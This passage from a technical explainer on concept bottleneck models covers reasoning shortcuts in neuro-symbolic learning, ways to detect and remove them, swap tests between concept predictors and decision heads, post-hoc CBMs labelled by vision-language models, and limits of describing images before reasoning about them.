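The score of 0.07 is almost exactly what a model would get if it used one name for all even digits and another for all odd ones. Each name can match only one digit. For that digit, recall is 1 and precision is 1/5, which gives an F1 of 1/3. The other eight digits score 0, so the average is 0.067. Bortolotti and colleagues also measure *collapse*, the extent to which a model merges different true concepts. This model's collapse was 0.80, which is also consistent with using two names for ten digits. They attribute the collapse to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to settle on simple solutions. Training often found one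 of the simplest of the many maps that fit the labels.

Measuring collapse cannot replace checking the learned concepts against the true ones, though. The self-explainable network had a collapse of only 0.01 on parity, but its concept score was 0.49.

A third task used CLEVR images with two to four simple objects and three classes. One class requires a large cube and a large cylinder. DeepProbLog scored 0.99 on labels and 0.25 on concepts. The class definitions mention only two of the eight colours, so the network can predict the labels correctly without distinguishing green from brown.

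Under the theorem, addition has no shortcuts for a model that fits perfectly, but a model that fits almost perfectly can still learn poor concepts and an even worse rule. The CBM in the table was trained with a small extra term that encourages it to use all ten names. Without that term, its label score stayed at 0.98, but its concept score fell to 0.74 and its rule score to 0.37. A builder who has proved that a task has no shortcuts should still check some concepts by hand.

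### Pairs missing from the training data

In another experiment, the training data for the parity task left out every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model can then fit the labels by mapping even digits to 0 and odd digits to 1, and subtracting the second value from the first. Even minus even and odd minus odd correctly give 0, and odd minus even correctly gives 1. The missing pairs give −1, which is not a valid label.

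Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM on these data with different kinds of supervision. Concept labels gave the true digit for each image, and rule labels paired true digits with their correct answers, to train the head directly.

| Concept labels | Rule labels | Labels, seen pairs | Labels, unseen pairs | Rule, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| None | All | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
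| All | None | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| All | All | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

All four models did well on the kinds of pairs they had trained on. Rule labels alone did not improve the score on unseen pairs, because the head still received the wrong concepts. Concept labels alone raised the score to 0.40. The predicted digits were now right, but nothing in the training data determined the head's answer when an even digit came first and an odd one second.

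With both kinds of labels, the model classified 97% of unseen pairs correctly by this measure, but its rule still scored only 0.69 on them. That score is an average over runs that varied widely, by about 0.27 either way, so training sometimes produced a good rule and sometimes did not. The test is also narrow, because every unseen pair has an odd sum and a head that predicted "odd" for any unfamiliar input would pass.

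This problem also affects ordinary CBMs with full concept annotations. If two concepts nearly always occur together in the training data, the head can rely on either one, and we cannot tell which from the labels.

### Checking a rule before training

Whether a task allows shortcuts depends on the rule, on which combinations occur in the data, and on how the predictor is built. Developers can therefore check for shortcuts before training a network. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) shows how to count the deterministic shortcuts under a fixed rule. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) provides a program, countrss, that does this using software for counting the solutions of logical formulas. It can count exactly or, for harder tasks, approximately.

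*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the question as a constraint puzzle. Suppose a network's four outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order, and the only constraints are that the first and last outputs sum to 3 and the middle two also sum to 3. If each output must stand for a different digit, eight assignments satisfy the constraints. One is the intended assignment, and the other seven are shortcuts.

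Their program lists all the solutions. If there is more than one, it adds constraints that rule out the wrong solutions, and it needs at most as many additions as there are shortcuts. In this example, fixing the second output as 1 forces the third to be 2 and leaves two solutions, since the first and last can still trade places. (The paper says four, which would be right if two outputs could stand for the same digit.)

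A quicker check is to see whether swapping two digits turns one solution into another. If so, the task has a shortcut. But a task can have shortcuts even when no swap does this. Suppose each of three outputs must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Then the solutions are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1), and swapping two digits never turns one into another.

Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a rule set is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large rule set, although a solver may still handle many real ones.

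A builder should also turn on the program's option to search for solutions in which different outputs stand for the same digit. By default, the program considers only solutions in which every output stands for a different digit. In the parity task with four digits, that would find 7 of the 31 shortcuts and miss all the ones that merge digits, which are the kind the trained models tended to learn. The default can also make an unsafe rule look safe. For example, if the only constraint on two outputs is that the second is at least as large as the first, then (0, 1) is the only solution with different values, but (0, 0) and (1, 1) also satisfy the constraint.

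### What each remedy removes

The four-digit parity task shows how much each remedy can achieve in the ideal case. The table starts from the 32 maps that fit when one shared network processes the digits separately and the rule is fixed. (It ignores the option of reporting the digits in the wrong order.)

| Addition to the training | Maps that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 |
| Concept labels for one digit | 8 |
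| Concept labels for two digits | 4 |
| Different digits must get different names | 8 |
| Different names, and concept labels for one digit | 2 |
| A second task | 2 |
| A second task, and concept labels for one digit | 1 |

*Processing objects separately* with a shared network, as this example already does, leaves only 32 possible maps and needs no labels. If the network saw both digits at once, it could output any of the eight even-sum pairs for each even-sum image, and likewise for odd sums, giving 8⁸ × 8⁸ maps, or about 280 trillion. The method requires inputs that divide into objects of the same kind, such as digits or the objects in a CLEVR scene once a detector has found them. A bone spur and a narrowed joint space cannot share one predictor in this way.

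*Concept labels* are the most direct remedy. Labelling one digit rules out the 16 maps that flip parity and halves the number that remain. Each further labelled digit halves it again. In the experiments, concept labels were the remedy that improved every measure. When the head is learned, they fix the concepts but do not guarantee that the head learns the correct rule.

*Several tasks with shared concepts* help because a shortcut must fit all of them. The second task in the table asks whether at least one of the two digits is 2 or more. This task alone has 15 shortcuts and parity alone has 31, but only one map, which swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, is a shortcut for both. It is hard to find enough different tasks that use the same concepts.

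*Reconstruction* adds a second network, trained to redraw the image from the concepts. If the predictor assigned 0 and 2 the same concept, the second network could not redraw both correctly, so training pushes the predictor to keep them apart. Since the concepts don't describe handwriting, the predictor also outputs some unnamed numbers for style. The guarantee assumes that these numbers contain no information about which digit is in the image. If they do contain such information, the second network can use it to redraw the digit, and the concepts can stay merged.

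*Entropy maximisation* rewards the model for using all the concept values about equally often. Like reconstruction, it discourages merging, and it takes less compute, but it does not determine which name belongs to which digit.

*Contrastive learning* trains the network to output similar concepts for altered copies of the same image, such as cropped or blurred ones, and different concepts for different images.

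Bortolotti and colleagues tried these last three on parity, using a CBM and a model that learns its rule as a table. Concept and rule scores did not improve, even with all three combined. Only contrastive learning clearly reduced collapse. Reducing collapse need not improve the concepts, because even a perfect ban on it leaves eight maps in the table, and with ten digits it leaves 2 × 5! × 5! = 28,800. Rule labels did not help either, since parity has shortcuts even when the model knows the rule.

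*Prototypes* need only one labelled example of each concept. The network classifies new inputs by their similarity to these examples. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), such methods provably reduce shortcuts if the concepts are reasonably easy to tell apart. A drawback, according to the same paper, is that earlier versions need a training loss designed by hand for each new task.

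### Flagging ambiguous concepts with an ensemble

If a builder cannot remove a shortcut, the model can at least indicate which concepts are uncertain. BEARS, a method from 2024, trains several concept predictors to fit the labels while differing from one another, then averages their outputs. For an image of a pedestrian, one predictor may output "pedestrian" and another "red light". The average gives each concept a probability of 0.5, which shows the user that the training data do not determine which one is correct.

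A single network that predicts each concept independently cannot express this uncertainty without lowering the probability of the correct label. If it gave both concepts a probability of 0.5, DeepProbLog would compute a 0.25 chance that neither is present, and the probability of "stop" would fall to 0.75. Training penalises that drop, which pushes the network towards certainty about one concept or the other. The ensemble instead puts half of the probability on "pedestrian only" and half on "red light only". Both imply "stop", so the probability of "stop" stays at 1 even though the concepts are uncertain. Takemura and colleagues cite 2025 work showing that the independence assumption, common in neuro-symbolic systems, prevents models from detecting their own shortcuts.

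Bortolotti and colleagues adapted BEARS to learned rules. They trained the first predictor together with the rule, then froze the rule and trained the other predictors to fit it. On parity, the concept score rose from 0.07 for the same model without an ensemble to 0.30, and collapse fell from 0.80 to 0.22. But the rule score fell from 0.50 to 0.36, and on addition, where there was no ambiguity, the label score dropped from 0.91 to 0.76. Because all the predictors share the first one's rule, their disagreement can indicate uncertainty about the concepts but not about the rule.

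Disagreement between maps is most useful for deciding what to label. If eight maps fit the data and each new concept label rules out half of the remaining maps, three labels are enough to find the right one. Takemura and colleagues show that in such favourable cases the number of labels grows only logarithmically with the number of maps. In the worst case, the builder has to label every concept on which the maps disagree.

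## Replacing one part and keeping the other

Concept labels, corrections and leakage scores all test a model with both of its original parts in place. A more direct test of modularity is to replace one part with its counterpart from another model. If information passes between the two parts only through the named concepts, label accuracy should barely change. A replacement can also expose existing errors, as the ambulance's new driving rule did.

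### The swap test

A builder needs two complete models with the same concept list and the same kind of concept value.

1. Train both models the same way, but from different random starting points and, if possible, on different images.
2. Measure the label accuracy of all four combinations of predictor and head on new images.
3. Average the two matched pairs, average the two swapped pairs, and subtract.

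Averaging matters because one predictor may be better than the other. After the swap, the head that receives the better predictor does better and the head that previously had it does worse, so the two effects roughly cancel in the average.

The figures in this table are constructed:

| Training | Predictor A, head A | Predictor B, head B | Predictor A, head B | Predictor B, head A | Cost of swapping |
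|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 78% | 79% | 78% | 0.5 points |
| Joint | 87% | 85% | 44% | 38% | 45 points |

The joint models look better until someone replaces a part.

Independently trained parts should still work after the swap because neither head has adapted to a particular predictor. The swap changes only which concept errors each head receives. With sequential training, the swap may reduce accuracy a little more, since each head has learned the patterns in its own predictor's outputs.

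A concept predictor and decision head that are trained together can develop an encoding that other models don't share. In the constructed example of leakage, the concept value was far from 0.5 when Y = 1 and closer to it when Y = 0. A second training run could equally well produce the opposite arrangement. Each model would then predict every label correctly with its own head, but swapping the heads would make every prediction wrong.

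Two runs can also learn the same code by chance, in which case the swap does not hurt performance. If both codes are equally likely, two models will match half the time, but five will all match only once in 16 times, so it is worth training several.

A swap can fail just because two predictors express the same information differently. One may give a typical black wing a score of 5 and the other a score of 2. The builder can use a few annotated images to put the scores on a common scale, then repeat the test. Embeddings are harder to compare. Rotating all of a model's vectors and adjusting the head to match leaves every prediction unchanged, so nothing in training makes two runs use the same coordinates. A swap between concept embedding models will therefore usually fail, even if their vectors contain the same information.

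A model can also pass this test without separating perception from reasoning. On the bird data with majority-vote labels, two predictors can each recognise the species and output its list of attributes. Their heads would be interchangeable even though neither predictor detects the wing. Two predictors built on the same pretrained network may also share its errors, so the test is stricter when they use different networks.

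Few researchers have published a crossed test of this kind. Most published experiments replace one part and retrain the other. That test is much easier to pass, because a new head can learn whatever code the old predictor uses. The more informative experiments keep a trained part unchanged or replace the head with a known rule.

### A new scanner for an old diagnosis network

The clearest early success is the eye-scan system in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018). The scans come from optical coherence tomography, which uses light to make a three-dimensional image of the retina. The system has two networks with a readable map between them.

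The first network labels every point of the scan as one of 15 classes, such as a layer of the retina, a pocket of fluid or an imaging artefact. It learned from 877 scans that people had partly labelled by hand. Its output is a three-dimensional tissue map that a doctor can inspect. The second network receives only this map. It learned from 14,884 maps with known outcomes to estimate the probabilities of several diseases and to recommend one of four levels of urgency for referral. It recommended the wrong level for 5.5% of 997 test patients.

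De Fauw and colleagues trained five copies of each network and combined every copy of one with every copy of the other, which gives 25 predictions per scan. When a scan is ambiguous, the five tissue maps can differ, and a doctor can compare them.

They then tried scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's machine. The unchanged system recommended the wrong level of urgency for 54 of them, or 46.6%. The researchers retrained the first network with 152 additional labelled scans from the new machine and left the diagnosis network as it was. Errors fell to 4, or 3.4%.

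With only 116 patients, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so the system may not have been better on the new machine than on the old one. But the drop from 54 errors to 4 is far too large to be due to chance. The hospital could keep the diagnosis network, which had taken thousands of cases to train.

People had labelled only 877 scans, so the diagnosis network trained almost entirely on imperfect maps from the first network, which makes this a case of sequential training. The replacement still worked, probably because the old and new versions of the first network were both trained to reproduce the same hand-drawn labels. The tissue map also contains far more information than a list of ten readings, including where the fluid is and how much there is, so it may leave out little that matters for the diagnosis.

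The experiment replaced only the concept predictor, which required new hand-made labels. Most later methods for replacing concept predictors are designed to avoid labeling by hand.

### Letting pretrained models label the concepts

A builder can use a vision-language model instead of a paid annotator to label whether a photograph shows a black wing. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) tests how good the resulting concepts are. It uses CLIP and two other pretrained models: LLaVA, which answers questions about an image, and Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around objects that match a phrase.

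Label quality depended heavily on the images. On the bird data, Grounding DINO's labels had 97% precision and 90% recall, averaged over the concepts. On celebrity faces, no model exceeded 69% on either measure. Results were worst on Shapes3D, where the best model, CLIP, reached only about 30%, even though the concepts are simple shapes and colours. Debole and colleagues suspect that computer-generated pictures are too unlike the photographs these models learned from.

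They then trained CBMs on the labels and compared them with an ordinary CBM trained on the datasets' own concept labels. All the models used the same concept list. In each cell below, the first number is the F1 score for the final label and the second is the AUC for the concepts. The final label is whether a particular red object is present (Shapes3D), the person's recorded gender (faces) or the species (birds).

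| Source of concept labels | Shapes3D | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| CLIP (label-free CBM) | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

On the faces, every model trained on a pretrained model's labels matched or beat the ordinary CBM at predicting the final label, despite much worse concept predictions. On the birds, Grounding DINO gave by far the best concepts of the three but the worst species predictions. The image network for the birds had already been trained on the same bird data, so its features could reveal the species regardless of what the concept layer was supposed to contain.

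The concept figures need some caution because an average AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, which is odd for so many concepts. The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute values. The annotators are also small or old by current standards. Debole and colleagues note that larger models might label better, but that builders rarely use them for this because of the computing they require.

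A pretrained model's accuracy on birds is a poor guide to its accuracy on x-rays, so a builder who wants to use one should first have people annotate a sample of her own images to check the model against.

### Putting the correct rule on a post-hoc CBM

A *post-hoc CBM* reuses a network already trained for another purpose. Developers freeze the network, train a small layer, usually linear, to turn its internal features into concept values, and then train a head on those values. The concept labels come from a separate set of annotated images or from a vision-language model.

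In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) kept each concept predictor but replaced its decision head, which amounts to half a swap test. Each picture shows one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square, and a known rule assigns it to one of 36 classes based on these properties. They measured label accuracy for each concept predictor, first with the head trained for it and then with a head that applies the correct rule.

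| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Own head | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

All the models look nearly perfect with their own heads, but when the correct rule replaces the head, the model trained on Grounding DINO's labels does little better than guessing, which would give about 3%.

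That model also shows why a builder should not rely on average concept accuracy. An object has only one colour, so a predictor that marks every colour absent is right about most of them but gives the rule no colour to use. Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that Grounding DINO had difficulty detecting the concepts in these pictures, which fits this explanation.

The labels can also be right when concept accuracy is low. A predictor trained on one set of multi-object pictures had only 70% concept accuracy on single objects, yet applying the correct rule to its outputs gave the right label 99% of the time. This can happen when the rule picks the highest-scoring colour, because a predictor can put scores on the wrong side of the threshold and still rank the colours correctly.

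### Different pictures and systematic errors

Schmalwasser and colleagues trace the failures to two causes, one of which is that the concept labels come from pictures unlike those in the task. "Striped" may mean the same thing in both collections, but stripes on a wall produce different internal features from stripes on a small square.

A builder can estimate this problem without any concept labels for her own images. She trains a classifier to tell the two collections apart from the frozen network's features. If the classifier is wrong with frequency ε, the estimated distance between the collections is

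d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

and, apart from some smaller terms,

concept error on the task ≤ concept error on the annotated collection + d/2

If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is zero. If it is wrong 10% of the time, d/2 is 0.8, and since the error cannot exceed 1, the bound is almost uninformative. But the estimates had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the actual errors, so they are useful for choosing between annotated collections.

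The other cause is systematic errors in the labels. Suppose a vision-language model reports a boat whenever it detects water. A predictor trained on its labels will learn to detect water. Random mistakes do less damage because they tend to cancel out. Let c̃ be the label a pretrained model supplies, c the true value and a(x) any internal feature of the frozen network. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that training on c̃ gives the right predictor if

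average of (c̃ − c) · a(x) = 0

for every feature, meaning that the errors are unrelated to anything the network computes.

Flipping a quarter of the labels at random does not quite satisfy this condition, because the error then depends on whether the concept is present. The average label is 0.75 when the concept is present and 0.25 when it is absent, so the predictor should learn probabilities near those values instead of 1 and 0. Both are still on the correct side of 0.5, which may explain the 98% in the table. However, a head trained on true values might need the predictor's values rescaled to the full range from 0 to 1.

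The paper suggests using the correlation between errors and features to rank pretrained models as annotators. By that measure, Grounding DINO was best by a small margin (0.142) and DINOv3 was worst (0.155). With the correct rule, the order reversed: Grounding DINO scored 4% and DINOv3 scored 78%. The correlation does not measure how many errors there are, so it cannot replace a direct test with a known rule.

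### Concepts with made-up names

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built post-hoc CBMs with different kinds of concept names for ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Some models used relevant phrases written by a language model. Others used terms from Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes", or random strings, such as "hboxpfschan". With the usual linear design, models with Roman law terms or random strings still classified more than 85% of the photographs correctly.

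This is possible because a vision-language model can compute a similarity between an image and any text, including nonsense. Each string therefore gives a number that varies between photographs, and the head can use those numbers even if they mean nothing to a person.

In the linear design, it can use them very easily. If a is the list of image features, W_c the concept layer and W_f the head, the model computes

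W_f W_c a = W a

where W is the product of the two layers, and so is just another linear layer. Suppose there are two features, a₁ and a₂, and the two "concepts" are a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. A head that adds the concepts and halves the result gets a₁ back. Subtracting them and halving gives a₂. The head has recovered the original features, and it makes no difference what the concepts were called. Training the two layers one after the other does not prevent this.

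Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step inside the concept predictor so that the two layers no longer merge into one. Accuracy on ImageNet100 fell by about 25 percentage points when they replaced the relevant concepts with random strings. They conclude that predictions now depend on the concepts. But the model with relevant concepts scored about 85%, so the model with random strings must still have scored around 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. The non-linear step makes it harder to recover the features from meaningless numbers but does not prevent it.

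They also propose a check that a builder can run before training. For each image, it takes the 100 phrases most similar to it and uses entropy to measure how evenly the similarity is spread over them. A perfectly even spread gives ln 100, or 4.61. On ImageNet100, random strings scored 4.57, Roman law terms 4.50 and the relevant phrases 3.66. On the birds, random strings scored 4.55 and the human-chosen attributes 4.31, so the check separates good lists from bad ones less clearly when the classes are very similar.

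### Why random directions are enough

In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) measured how quickly accuracy rises with the number of meaningless concepts. They drew phrases at random from a dictionary and used them as concepts to classify the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10. With 64 phrases, a CBM reached 90% accuracy, compared with about 95% for a linear classifier given all 512 of CLIP's image features.

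To see why, think of each photograph as a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each feature. A concept is a direction in that space, and its value is the point's position along that direction. Take two photographs whose points are a distance D apart. Along a single random direction, their squared separation is D²/d on average, but it varies a lot, and some directions hardly separate them at all. Add up the squared separations over R random directions, and the total is about

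R · D²/d

with a typical relative error of √(2/R). That is 18% for 64 directions and 6% for 512. Points that were far apart therefore stay far apart, and points that were close together stay close. If photographs of cats and trucks form separate groups in the original space, they will usually form separate groups in the list of concept values too.

Wang and Paschke show that if a linear classifier can separate the classes using the features, it can very probably also do so using random concepts, provided the number of concepts is proportional to d. With d independent directions, the head can recover the features exactly, as in the example with a₁ and a₂. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that fewer can be enough, since m random concepts can suffice when the photographs' features vary in only m dimensions. Telling ten classes apart doesn't take many dimensions, which probably explains why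 64 phrases did so well.

Wang and Paschke's own design spreads the concepts over a decision tree. For example, the model first separates animals from vehicles using one small group of concepts, then uses another group to separate the animals, so each decision uses only a few directions. With 60 concepts in total, the tree matched an ordinary CBM on CIFAR-10 when the concepts were relevant (91.6% accuracy against about 91%) but did much worse when they were random phrases (76.5% against 89.2%). The tree does not directly test what the concepts mean, though, and it lost its advantage in exposing meaningless ones when each decision received as many random phrases as the whole ordinary CBM.

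### When a value deserves its name

These results show that label accuracy is no evidence that a post-hoc concept matches its name. A value called "black wing" may still track black wings very well, even if a random string would have been just as useful to the head. Builders who report the accuracy of a post-hoc CBM should also report the result for the same number of random strings, because only the difference between the two can count in favour of the concepts. With 400 concepts on the bird data, Wang and Paschke found a difference of 13 points for one ordinary CBM, but on CIFAR-10 it was only about two.

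Until someone has checked the value against annotated images, a more accurate name for it would be "similarity to the phrase 'black wing'". The phrase is what the builder typed in, and checking the value against the annotations shows whether it detects black wings.

If two post-hoc CBMs take their concept values directly from the same frozen network's similarity scores for the same phrases, their concept predictors are identical, and their heads would pass the swap test even if every phrase were a random string. The builder should therefore run the test with two different vision-language models and include a list of random strings as a control. "Black wing" should mean roughly the same thing in both models, but there is no reason to expect that of a string like "hboxpfschan".

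Tapli and colleagues combined four image networks with four vision-language models, and accuracy on ImageNet100 ranged from 85.6% to 96.1%. Because they trained a model for each combination, the experiment shows that the design works with many components, but not that a trained head would still work with a different predictor.

### When a description loses the detail

In some systems, one part describes the whole scene, and a separate program or language model reasons about that description. The objection from *Position* about lost detail applies here. It is easy to say that a cat is on a table, but much harder to describe a tangle of lines precisely enough for someone else to work out which ones cross. *Position* argues that today's vision-language models have the same problem internally, because they turn an image into features aligned with text and then reason about those features.

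Its evidence is the Turing Eye Test, a set of 490 images that people can read but that are hard to put into words. Some hide text in a larger scene, some show distorted letters, some show coloured dots like those in a colour blindness test, and some merge several Chinese characters into one. None of the 15 models tested got more than 2.5% right on any of the four tasks at the first attempt. Even with 32 attempts per image, the highest score was 5%. Three worked examples in the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the merged characters to 7.5% but barely helped on the other tasks.

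The models in the test, which included Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones have since replaced them, so a builder would have to run the test again to learn how a model released in late 2026 would do.

The most useful experiment in the paper retrained one part of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and left the rest unchanged. The vision encoder turns the image into features, the adapter converts them for the language model, and the language model produces the answer.

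| Part retrained | Hidden text | Distorted letters | Coloured dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model only | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Adapter only | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Vision encoder only | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |

This supports the claim that better reasoning cannot make up for missing detail, but it weakens the claim that the separation itself is at fault. As with the eye scans, replacing the perception part was enough. The adapter and the language model stayed the same, and the answers were mostly right once the encoder supplied the right features, so the connection between the parts could evidently carry enough information for these tasks.

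*Position* replies that the improvement did not carry over to similar tasks in a different visual style, so the encoder may have learned the look of these particular puzzles. This limitation concerns how well the encoder generalises, not whether a separate reasoner can use its output. The paper also accepts that describing first and reasoning later works well for many tasks that do not depend on fine spatial detail.

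### One description, several reasoners

Results are more encouraging for tasks that depend on properties people can name. In *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning*, Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026) describe each object in a CLEVR scene by its size, shape, colour and material, then freeze that description and pass it to a separate reasoner. They test whether this prevents shortcuts on CLEVR-Hans3, where properties irrelevant to the class always appear alongside the relevant ones in the training images. This pairing does not hold in the test images.

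An ordinary image network scored 100% on the training images but only 70.3% on the test images. The two-stage system, with concept labels for 15% of the training images, scored 98.7% on the training images and 98.4% on the test images. On a harder version of the task with seven classes, it scored 92.4% and 89.1%, while the same reasoner given the true concepts scored 93.6% on the test images. Describing the images by their concepts therefore lost little of the information this task required.

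Tiwari and colleagues also gave the same frozen description to four reasoners, which had to judge statements such as "a blue cylinder is to the left of a red object". With 15% of the labels, a system that learns logical rules averaged 96.9% over five statements. A decision tree, a Bayesian network and a neuro-symbolic question-answering system scored between 68% and 71%, and did no better than that with 75% of the labels. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that their concepts work with many kinds of reasoner, but in these tests the choice of reasoner mattered much more than the extra labels.

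The high score is also weaker evidence of accurate concepts than it seems. With labels for only 1% of the images, the description had the right colour for 36.7% of objects, yet the rule learner averaged 93.9%. A comparison model got 12.1% of the colours right, about the same as guessing among eight, and averaged 95.9%. Both scored this well even though three of the five statements mention colours. Either most statements are false for most scenes, so that answering "no" is usually right, or the reasoner used other information in the soft concept values. Repeating the test with shuffled colour values would show whether colour mattered at all.

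Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that their compressed description filters out fine detail and may do worse on highly textured images. *Position* raises a similar objection. The two sets of results are compatible because CLEVR-Hans requires four properties of each object, all of which are on the list, while no short list of properties would be enough to read the hidden text.

A builder can test whether the problem is the reasoner or the description by giving people the description without the image. If they can work out the answer and the reasoner cannot, she should replace the reasoner. If they cannot work it out either, the description needs more information. *Position* instead proposes letting the reasoner go back to the image whenever necessary, but this opens a side channel unless the reasoner is limited to queries about named properties, such as whether there is a cyst.
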